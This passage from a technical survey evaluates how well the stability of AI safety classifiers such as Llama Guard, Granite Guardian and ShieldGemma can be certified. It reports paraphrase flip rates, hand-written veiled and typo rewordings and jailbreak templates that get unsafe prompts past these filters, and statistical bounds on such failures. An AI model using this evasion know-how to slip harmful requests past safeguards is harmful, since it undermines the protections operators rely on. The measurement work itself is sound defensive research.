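A box around prompts that the classifier does flag would be only slightly more informative, because the last layer is linear. If several vectors all have z above some level, any weighted average of them does too, because its z is the same weighted average of their z values. So if the classifier flags each prompt in a set, it also flags their entire convex hull. Checking the hull is equivalent to running the classifier on the known prompts, and a box around them can fail only in the space outside the hull. In the example with a threshold of 0.8, the classifier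 flags both points and everything between them, but the unrotated box fails at a corner that may not correspond to any sentence.

This shortcut doesn't apply to Casadio and colleagues' classifier, which has a hidden layer of ReLU units. Such a classifier can label two vectors correctly and a point between them incorrectly, so a proof about the whole region can rule out errors that tests of the known sentences would miss.

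Passing the box test is not always desirable either. For GPT-2, the single box had a precision of 56%, which Kezins and colleagues define as the share of harmless prompts outside it. A classifier that passed the test for this box would have to flag the other 44% of harmless prompts.

### Coverage under a fitted distribution

The mixture figures come from a different calculation. Kezins and colleagues describe the 10,000 vectors by a Gaussian mixture, a weighted sum of bell-shaped distributions, and compute how much of it lies on the flagged side of the threshold. If component c has weight π_c, mean μ_c and covariance Σ_c, then z follows a normal distribution with

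mean m_c = w·μ_c + b
variance s_c² = wᵀ Σ_c w

For a threshold t, the coverage is

Σ π_c [1 − Φ((log(t/(1 − t)) − m_c) / s_c)]

where Φ gives the share of a standard normal distribution below a value. With one component, a mean of 1, a standard deviation of 1 and a threshold of 0.5, the coverage is 84%.

Kezins and colleagues call this a probabilistic certificate. It gives an average over hypothetical vectors, and its accuracy depends on how well the bell curves fit. Unlike a certificate from randomized smoothing, it guarantees nothing about any particular text, so 90% coverage does not identify which texts are in the remaining 10%.

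The coverage figures also match the ordinary test results poorly. GPT-2 ranks prompts worst of the three classifiers but has the highest coverage at the balanced threshold. BERT flagged 86 of the 100 harmful test prompts but has only 55% coverage, and Llama-3.1-8B flagged all 100 but has 80% coverage. The 100 test prompts may differ from the other 10,000, or the fit may be poor. For Llama-3.1-8B, Kezins and colleagues had to ignore correlations between coordinates, because estimating them all would have required far more than 10,000 prompts.

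Counting how many of the 10,000 prompts score above the threshold would help settle the matter. Each prompt's score is known, so the count requires no fitting. For BERT, the mixture has one component and includes all correlations, so it reduces the 10,000 scores to the mean and variance of z and assumes a normal distribution.

Coverage also doesn't measure false alarms. BERT's coverage rises to 100% at the cautious threshold of 0.13, but the reported precision implies that the classifier then flags 59 of the 100 harmless test prompts. GPT-2 reaches 98% coverage while flagging 83 of them.

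### Why the largest model was hardest to enclose

The Llama classifier had the best ranking accuracy, but its representations of harmful prompts were the hardest to enclose. A single box built from 9,900 harmful prompts contained 23% of 100 held-out harmful prompts for Llama, compared with 83% for GPT-2. Using several boxes raised Llama's figure to at most 28%. Kezins and colleagues suggest that the larger model spreads its representations of harm over a wide area, and that this may help it classify well.

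The number of dimensions offers a simpler explanation for much of the gap. A new point lies inside the box only if it stays between the lowest and highest known values in every coordinate. For one coordinate, the chance that a new prompt falls outside the range of 9,900 similar ones is 2 in 9,901. GPT-2 has 768 coordinates, assuming Kezins and colleagues used the smallest version, and Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096. If the coordinates were independent, the box would contain

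(1 − 2/9,901)⁷⁶⁸ ≈ 86% of new prompts for GPT-2
(1 − 2/9,901)⁴⁰⁹⁶ ≈ 44% of new prompts for Llama-3.1-8B

The first figure is close to the observed 83%. The second is well above the observed 23%, but it still implies a large drop even if the models represented harm in the same way. Rotating the box to fit the known points probably lowers the share further, because it makes the box too tight in some directions, and this effect grows with the number of dimensions. Kezins and colleagues list high dimensionality as a limitation of boxes. They also found that a region based on a mixture could contain 97% of held-out harmful prompts for the same Llama classifier, which suggests that using a box was a large part of why the share was so low.

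The results cover only three classifiers, all trained by the same researchers and tested on one type of harm, so they can't establish a general trend with model size. They do suggest that boxes drawn around examples become less useful as vectors get longer, and large guard models have long vectors.

### Where a new paraphrase lands

Suppose that an operator has a box R that passes the check. To certify a text x, the operator must also prove that the encoder E puts every permitted rewrite into the box:

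E(x′) is in R for every x′ in B(x)

The results of Casadio and colleagues and of Kezins and colleagues cover vectors that reach the classifier's final part, but neither guarantees that a given paraphrase will produce one of those vectors. Kezins and colleagues say that their method leaves the transformer unverified and that verifying the whole classifier remains an open problem. They add that they can't turn a failing vector back into a prompt, and that their guarantee doesn't cover types of harm missing from their 10,000 examples.

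With a limit on how far rewording can move the vector, the operator could certify a decision without needing a box around sample paraphrases. If every rewrite moves the vector by at most ρ, then z changes by at most ‖w‖ρ, where ‖w‖ is the length of the weight vector. In the earlier example, ‖w‖ is √5, or about 2.24. A text at the centre of the box has z = 2.5, and a threshold of 0.7 corresponds to z = 0.85, so the decision is stable if ρ is below about 0.74.

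Finding ρ requires a definition of B(x) and bounds on the whole transformer, and these bounds become very loose after a few layers. Regions were meant to avoid both requirements, but a guarantee about sentences still requires both.

An operator could sample paraphrases to estimate what share of them fall inside the box. If 300 new paraphrases from one language model all do, the operator can be 95% confident that at least 99% of that model's paraphrases of the text do too. But running the classifier on the same 300 paraphrases would give the same assurance about its decisions directly. Neither test covers a user who searches for the exceptions.

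Casadio and colleagues propose putting a small verified classifier in front of a large language model to send dangerous queries to a tightly controlled system. They suggest using the verified boxes and the classifier together, so that the classifier can catch queries outside the boxes. The boxes then add no detections, because the classifier already flags everything in a verified box, but they are useful for training the classifier and checking it before deployment. The filter still depends on the unverified encoder, so a user can get past it, without contradicting any proof, by finding a wording that the encoder places far from other wordings of the same query.

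## Measured decision changes when safety classifiers read paraphrases

Researchers can measure how easily a user can find a wording that changes a classifier's decision. They take a text, have a person or a language model reword it, and compare the classifier's decisions on the two versions. This works for free-form paraphrases and for any classifier, including closed commercial ones. Each changed decision is a counterexample to stability if the paraphrase preserves the meaning of the text.

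### Six open classifiers

Pinneri and Louizos of Qualcomm tested two sizes each of Llama Guard 3, IBM's Granite Guardian 3.1 and Google's ShieldGemma. A small language model, Qwen 1.5 4B, answered prompts from ToxiGen, paraphrased its own answers, and discarded paraphrases it classified as different in meaning. The classifiers then scored every version for safety, with 0.5 as the threshold.

The label flip rate is the share of original responses for which at least one paraphrase changes the decision. The table gives this rate by the safety score of the original response.

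| Classifier | Confidently unsafe (0 to 0.25) | Ambiguous (0.25 to 0.75) | Confidently safe (0.75 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3, 1B | 75.0% | 76.9% | 0.80% |
| Llama Guard 3, 8B | 50.0% | 83.3% | 0.25% |
| Granite Guardian 3.1, 2B | 35.7% | 48.6% | 0.77% |
| Granite Guardian 3.1, 8B | 60.0% | 23.6% | 0.06% |
| ShieldGemma, 2B | 53.1% | 51.4% | 0.49% |
| ShieldGemma, 9B | 38.9% | 50.0% | 0.58% |

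The high rates come from very few responses. Pinneri and Louizos don't report how many responses each band holds, but the percentages in their tables limit the possible counts. For the two Llama Guard models, all the rates are consistent with a test set of 2,055 responses, of which only 28 were in the confidently unsafe band for the 1B model and 8 for the 8B model. Over the whole set, the flip rate would be 2.8% for the 1B model and 1.2% for the 8B model.

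In the unsafe band, neither model family gives good evidence about whether larger models are steadier. Llama Guard's rate of changed decisions fell from 75% at 1B to 50% at 8B, while Granite Guardian's rose from 36% at 2B to 60% at 8B, but these rates may come from very few responses. If Llama Guard's 50% is 4 of 8 responses, the true rate could be anywhere from 16% to 84%. Granite Guardian's rates could come from counts as small as 5 of 14 and 3 of 5.

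For security, the most relevant figure is the share of flagged responses that can pass the filter when paraphrased. Pinneri and Louizos also split the responses at the threshold. Between 59% and 80% of the responses that a classifier flagged had at least one paraphrase that passed, while only 0.5% to 4.3% of the responses that passed had at least one paraphrase that was flagged.

Selection may explain part of this asymmetry. Nearly all the responses scored as safe, and some of the few low scores were probably false alarms triggered by particular wording. Rewording those responses would tend to return their scores to normal. The small language model may also have softened toxic statements when it paraphrased them. The responses had no human safety labels, so the flip rates don't distinguish corrected false alarms from harmful text that the classifier missed.

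### How many of the paraphrases were valid

In the filter test described earlier, 36% of the accepted pairs were false matches at the basic cut-off and 8% at a much stricter one. Pinneri and Louizos cite the 8% figure to support their experiment, but they describe the cut-off as adjustable and don't say which one they used when measuring flip rates.

Even the lower error rate can inflate the flip rate, because a single wrong paraphrase that changes the decision is enough to count as a flip. If 8% of accepted paraphrases were wrong, independently of each other, a set of ten would contain at least one wrong paraphrase 57% of the time, though many of those paraphrases would not change the decision.

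A smaller test by Pinneri and Louizos avoids this problem. They wrote and checked a set of refusals by hand, then had Llama Guard 8B score each one as the answer to many different prompts. For 14 of the 19 refusals they compared with a standard one, at least one prompt produced scores more than 0.5 apart, so the two refusals fell on opposite sides of the threshold. Even "I am sorry, I cannot assist with that.", which had an average score of 0.98, differed from the standard refusal by 0.96 on one prompt.

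This is stronger evidence that harmless rewording can change a decision, and it suggests that the changes are rare but large. They do little practical harm here, because a filter that blocks a refusal only replaces one non-answer with another.

### Training a classifier to be consistent

Pinneri and Louizos also tried to reduce the flips by training on paraphrases, without human labels. The classifier scores the n versions of a response, the method chooses one target score p̂ for the whole set, and training reduces the average distance from it:

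loss = (1/n) Σ |pᵢ − p̂|

A classifier can score a set of paraphrases consistently at any value, so the choice of training target matters. Suppose five paraphrases have safety scores of 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.9 and 0.95. Training towards their mean of 0.55 would teach the classifier to pass all five, although it originally flagged the three lowest.

When Pinneri and Louizos used the mean of the paraphrases' scores as the training target, flip rates fell sharply, but largely because safety scores rose. Some classifiers no longer rated any response as confidently unsafe. Accuracy also fell slightly on BeaverTails, a benchmark of chatbot answers with human safety labels. Most paraphrases probably already scored near 1, so most targets were also near 1 and training mainly rewarded high scores.

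Their preferred method converts the scores to log-odds and uses the quartiles to check which side has the longer tail. If a few scores are unusually high, the target is the 25th percentile, which is 0.3 in the example. If a few are unusually low, the target is the 75th percentile. If the scores are roughly symmetric, it is the 40th.

With this target, Llama Guard 8B's average flip rate fell from 44.5% to 24.7%, and its accuracy on BeaverTails rose from 72.5% to 74.5%. The six classifiers' average flip rates fell by a mean of about 58%.

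These averages are misleading because they weight the three confidence bands equally, however many responses each band holds. Temperature scaling, for example, divides every log-odds score by a constant, which moves responses between bands but can't move a probability across 0.5. It therefore changes no decisions, yet it lowered the average flip rate of the untrained Llama Guard 8B from 44.5% to 20.3%, a larger improvement than training achieved.

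The next table gives the counts that fit the published rates for Llama Guard before and after training. In the first four rows, the first number is how many responses had a flip.

| Responses | 1B before | 1B after | 8B before | 8B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidently unsafe | 21 of 28 | 3 of 41 | 4 of 8 | 2 of 9 |
| Ambiguous | 20 of 26 | 68 of 147 | 15 of 18 | 43 of 84 |
| Confidently safe | 16 of 2,001 | 18 of 1,867 | 5 of 2,029 | 11 of 1,962 |
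| All | 57 of 2,055 | 89 of 2,055 | 24 of 2,055 | 56 of 2,055 |
| Flagged | 39 | 87 | 22 | 48 |
| Flagged in every version | 8 | 55 | 9 | 24 |

The 60.75% that Pinneri and Louizos publish for the ambiguous band of the trained 8B model is probably a misprint. The count, 43 of 84, gives 51.2%. That rate also reproduces their published average of 24.7%, whereas 60.75% gives an average of 27.8%.

If these counts are right, training increased the number of responses with a flip from 57 to 89 for the 1B model and from 24 to 56 for the 8B model. The average fell because many more responses moved into the ambiguous band, where the flip rate was now lower.

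Training did help by making both models stricter. The number of responses they flagged in every version rose from 8 to 55 for one model and from 9 to 24 for the other. In one example, Llama Guard 8B had scored a call to seclude mentally disabled people from society at 0.26, and a version that recommended separating them for their own protection at 0.87. After training, the scores were 0.09 and 0.25, so the classifier flagged both. The higher accuracy on BeaverTails suggests that some of the added strictness was justified.

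As a tradeoff, the share of passed responses with at least one flagged paraphrase rose in five of the six classifiers, for example from 0.5% to 1.6% for Llama Guard 8B. ShieldGemma's accuracy on BeaverTails remained below 50% at both model sizes, so making its decisions more consistent at this threshold has little value.

Pinneri and Louizos then tested styles absent from training: Shakespearean, legalese, overly dramatic and pirate talk. After training, flip rates in the confidently unsafe band fell for all six classifiers, but those in the confidently safe band rose for three, including Llama Guard 8B (from 6.5% to 10.0%) and Granite Guardian 8B (from 18.9% to 26.9%). Before training, the unusual styles flipped 6.5% of Llama Guard 8B's confidently safe responses, compared with 0.25% for ordinary paraphrases. Some of these flips may be reasonable, since turning a remark into a joke or a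 legal notice can change how offensive it is.

### Rewording meant to evade the filter

The paraphrases so far came from a program and weren't designed to evade classifiers. In *On Guardrail Models’ Robustness to Mutations and Adversarial Attacks*, Bassani and Sanchez (2025) tested 15 classifiers on prompts altered to hide their content. They used 100 plainly unsafe prompts and 100 safe ones. They wrote a "veiled" version of each unsafe prompt by hand, using euphemism, metaphor or ambiguous language, because automatic methods often changed the meaning. They also added a typo to each keyword in five different ways.

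Their 15 classifiers include the six that Pinneri and Louizos tested. The table shows the share of unsafe prompts that these six missed. In the typo column, a prompt counts as missed if the classifier passed any of its five versions. The last column shows how many safe prompts the classifier flagged when each typo replaced a letter with its neighbour on the keyboard.

| Classifier | Missed, original | Missed, any typo version | Missed, veiled | Safe prompts flagged, typos |
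|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3, 1B | 3% | 44% | 34% | 3% |
| Llama Guard 3, 8B | 1% | 20% | 32% | 2% |
| Granite Guardian 3.1, 2B | 1% | 1% | 9% | 19% |
| Granite Guardian 3.1, 8B | 1% | 5% | 6% | 27% |
| ShieldGemma, 2B | 26% | 56% | 51% | 1% |
| ShieldGemma, 9B | 28% | 48% | 49% | 0% |

The veiled prompts are the closest of these tests to a user deliberately rewording a harmful request. Llama Guard 3 8B missed 1 original prompt and 32 veiled ones, so at least 31 of its 100 decisions changed after a single rewrite. A veiled request can be less explicit than the original, and a reader who saw only the veiled version might not always recognise the harm. Still, this rate is much higher than the 1.2% estimated for the same classifier on automatic paraphrases, where a flip on any one of several versions counted as a change.

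Granite Guardian seems much steadier, partly because it tends to flag unusual text even when the text is safe. The 8B model flagged 1% of the safe prompts as written, 27% with neighbouring-key typos, and 92% when lookalike characters replaced letters. Bassani and Sanchez did not test veiled versions of safe prompts, so the false-alarm rates that accompany the low miss rates on veiled prompts are unknown.

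They also warn against reading too much into good results, because their unsafe prompts were all very unsafe and a classifier that catches them may miss subtler ones. A large increase in misses is firm evidence of a weakness, but a small one is little evidence of how the classifier would handle other prompts.

### Newer classifiers

Measurements from 2026 suggest that ordinary English rewording has little effect on many recent classifiers. *Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards* (2026) tests guards for AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with software tools. It compares six kinds of English paraphrase with a placebo condition that measures how often verdicts change from the guards' own noise. Paraphrasing did not change decisions beyond that noise. For nearly every guard, paraphrases further from the original caused no more flips than close ones. The exceptions were Gemma 4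 26B, whose flip rate rose from 0.6% to 1.6%, and Qwen 3.5 4B, which went from 0.7% to 1.8%.

The detection rate for harmful instructions fell in only one case, by 1.3 percentage points for gpt-oss-120b on terse versions. False alarm rates changed more. Polite, wordy phrasing lowered them by 4.8 points for Nemotron 3 Nano 4B and raised them by 3.0 points for Qwen 3.5 9B.

These results conflict less with Pinneri and Louizos's than the headline figures suggest, because Llama Guard's overall flip rate was also only a few per cent. The newer test's placebo is an important improvement, since without one a researcher can mistake random variation in a classifier's output for sensitivity to wording.

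Other changes of form have larger effects. *Shortcut Sensitivity in Agent-Safety Evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude Haiku 4.5, acting as a judge of an agent's next step, blocked 74% of safe records that contained a particular marker and 0.4% of those that didn't. The records also differed in other ways, so this comparison can't show that the marker caused the difference. But when the researchers edited two superficial cues in otherwise matched records, Haiku's blocking rate changed materially, and by more than after a formatting change.

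Mixing languages can also change a classifier's decision. *When Surface Form Changes Moderation Decisions* (2026) tested a moderation system that could allow a post, send it for human review or flag it. When posts were rewritten in a mixture of languages, the system sent for review or flagged many harmless posts that it had previously allowed, and it caught some hateful posts that it had missed. Rewording can therefore make a classifier stricter, and a test that counts only missed harm would not measure the extra burden on ordinary users.

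When the classifier is a general language model following written instructions, the operator's wording also affects its decisions. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026) tested 12 versions of the instructions for one judge, a Claude Sonnet model. The share of DeepSeek V3's answers that the judge labeled harmful ranged from 13.3% to 37.5%. Rewording the instructions without changing their structure or framing produced a spread of up to 20.1 points. A stability result for such a classifier therefore applies only to the exact instructions tested. The same problem affects attack tests in which a language model decides whether an attack succeeded.

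### Evidence for deployed classifiers

Developers' evidence for their deployed classifiers comes mostly from benchmarks and red-teaming. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes an input filter and an output filter trained on synthetic examples, which were generated from written rules about permitted and forbidden content. The main evidence is thousands of hours of red-teaming in which people tried to find a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that gets a model to answer many different harmful questions.

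The newer system from Cunningham and colleagues has similar support. They describe its protection against universal jailbreaks as robust and suggest automated red-teaming as a source of better training data, but they do not prove that a decision stays the same when the text is reworded.

Red-teaming is more demanding than testing with random paraphrases, because people learn from failed attempts and adapt. But a search for a universal jailbreak doesn't establish stability, since a classifier could block every universal strategy and still allow one rewording of a request it otherwise blocks. Red-team attempts also aren't independent random samples from a known source, so the number of failed attempts doesn't set an upper limit on the probability of success.

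### What a sample of rewrites can guarantee

Random sampling does give such a limit. Suppose that a share p of the rewrites produced by one program would flip the decision on a text. The chance that n independent rewrites include no flip is

(1 − p)ⁿ

If the flip rate were 0.3%, the chance of seeing no flips in 1,000 rewrites would be about 5%. A tester who draws 1,000 rewrites and sees no flips can therefore be 95% confident that the program's flip rate on this text is below 0.3%. The calculation doesn't require access to the classifier's weights or depend on assumptions about its size or the text's length.

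The same formula gives a persistent user's chance of finding a rewrite that flips the decision. If 0.1% of rewrites flip it, 3,000 independent tries have a 95% chance of including at least one flip. If a tester tries n rewrites and finds no flips, the tester still can't rule out, at 95% confidence, a flip rate that would give a user with n tries a 95% chance of success. To be 95% confident that the user's chance is below 5%, the tester needs about 58 times as many rewrites as the user has tries, with no flips among them. For a user with 1,000 tries, that is about 58,000 rewrites of a single text.

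In one attack test, Bassani and Sanchez inserted each of 100 unsafe prompts into 84 jailbreak templates collected from the internet, which added text to the prompts instead of rewording them. On average, a template got a prompt past Llama Guard 3 8B 10% of the time, but every prompt got past it with at least one template. An average rate can therefore understate how often an attacker succeeds by searching through many templates.

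The guarantee also covers only rewrites from the program that produced the sample. The 0.3% limit does not apply when a user chooses another language model, writes in slang or uses information from earlier refusals, whereas a certificate from randomized smoothing covers every text within its radius.

Rewrites of the same message tend to get the same decision, so ten rewrites each of 100 messages are not 1,000 independent tests. If none of the 100 messages has a flip, the tester can be 95% confident that fewer than 3% of similar messages would have one among ten such rewrites. To support a limit of 0.3% on the flip rate for single rewrites, each of the 1,000 rewrites would have to come from a different message.

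### Certificates over a distribution of prompts

Jawad, Landeau and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Certified Prompt Optimization for LLM-as-a-Judge Guardrails*, use this kind of calculation to choose a classifier's instructions. They look for instructions that let through as many harmless messages as possible while keeping the share of missed attacks below a chosen limit. If the classifier misses k of m sampled attacks, the upper limit on its true miss rate is

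Beta⁻¹(1 − β; k + 1, m − k)

Here β is the accepted chance that the limit is wrong, and Beta⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative beta distribution. This Clopper–Pearson limit is valid for any sample size. With m = 1,000 and β = 5%, the limit is 0.3% for no misses and about 0.8% for three.

Trying several sets of instructions on the same sample makes a lucky result more likely, so Jawad and colleagues divide β by the number of candidates. With 20 candidates and no misses in 1,000 attacks, the limit doubles from 0.3% to 0.6%. Their other method writes new instructions in response to earlier results. It restricts how much information the search gets from the protected sample, so the final guarantee remains valid.

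In tests on prompt injection, leaked system instructions and disclosure of sensitive information, the selected classifiers stayed within the permitted miss rate on new data. The guarantee assumes that future attacks come from the same distribution as the sample. It would also cover paraphrases if the sample contained paraphrased attacks in realistic proportions, but attackers would change those proportions once they learned which wordings work.

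Another group has developed certificates of this type for language model behaviour. *Quantitative Certification of Knowledge Comprehension in LLMs* bounds the probability that a model correctly answers a random question from a defined set. Chaudhary, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Certifying Counterfactual Bias in LLMs*, apply the idea to sets of prompts that differ only in the demographic group they mention. They add the same random prefix to every prompt in a set and check whether the model's answers differ in a biased way. Each certificate gives lower and upper limits on the probability of unbiased answers.

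This setup nearly suits a paraphrase test because it compares a model's behaviour across versions of the same prompt. A tester could replace the demographic variants with rewrites and count a set as a failure whenever two of its versions get different decisions. If 50 independent sets produced no failures, the two-sided 95% confidence interval for the probability of consistent decisions would have a lower limit of about 93%.

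Chaudhary and colleagues argue that certificates for language models must be probabilistic, since some prompt will always produce a bad answer. They found no consistent relationship between a model's size and its fairness. *Lumos*, a later paper by Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues (2025), introduces a programming language for defining the distribution of prompts and drawing independent samples from it. This makes a certificate's scope explicit, so other researchers can inspect or change it.

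Chaudhary and colleagues call statistical certification the strongest guarantee attainable for real deployments, which seems right for a large existing model that the tester can only query. But the guarantee covers only how often failures occur under a chosen distribution, so a classifier with a very good certificate can still have a known rewrite that gets through every time.

Sampling is also a poor way to show that rare failures exist. If 1,000 rewrites produce no flip, the confidence interval for the flip rate runs from zero to about 0.3%, or about 0.4% if the interval is two-sided. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) addresses the same problem for harmful outputs by steering a model towards generating them, which raises the lower limit while keeping it valid. A similar search could steer a rewriting program towards suspected flips and prove that the program's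 flip rate is above zero.

An evaluation can also combine statistical and deterministic methods. *BEAVER* (2025) computes deterministic bounds on a model's risk for each prompt, then uses a random sample of 300 prompts per task to bound how common risky prompts are. An operator could do the same with rewrites by certifying each message in a random sample against a synonym table. This would put an upper bound on the share of similar messages that lack a certificate, and each certified message in the sample would have a guarantee covering every substitution in the table.
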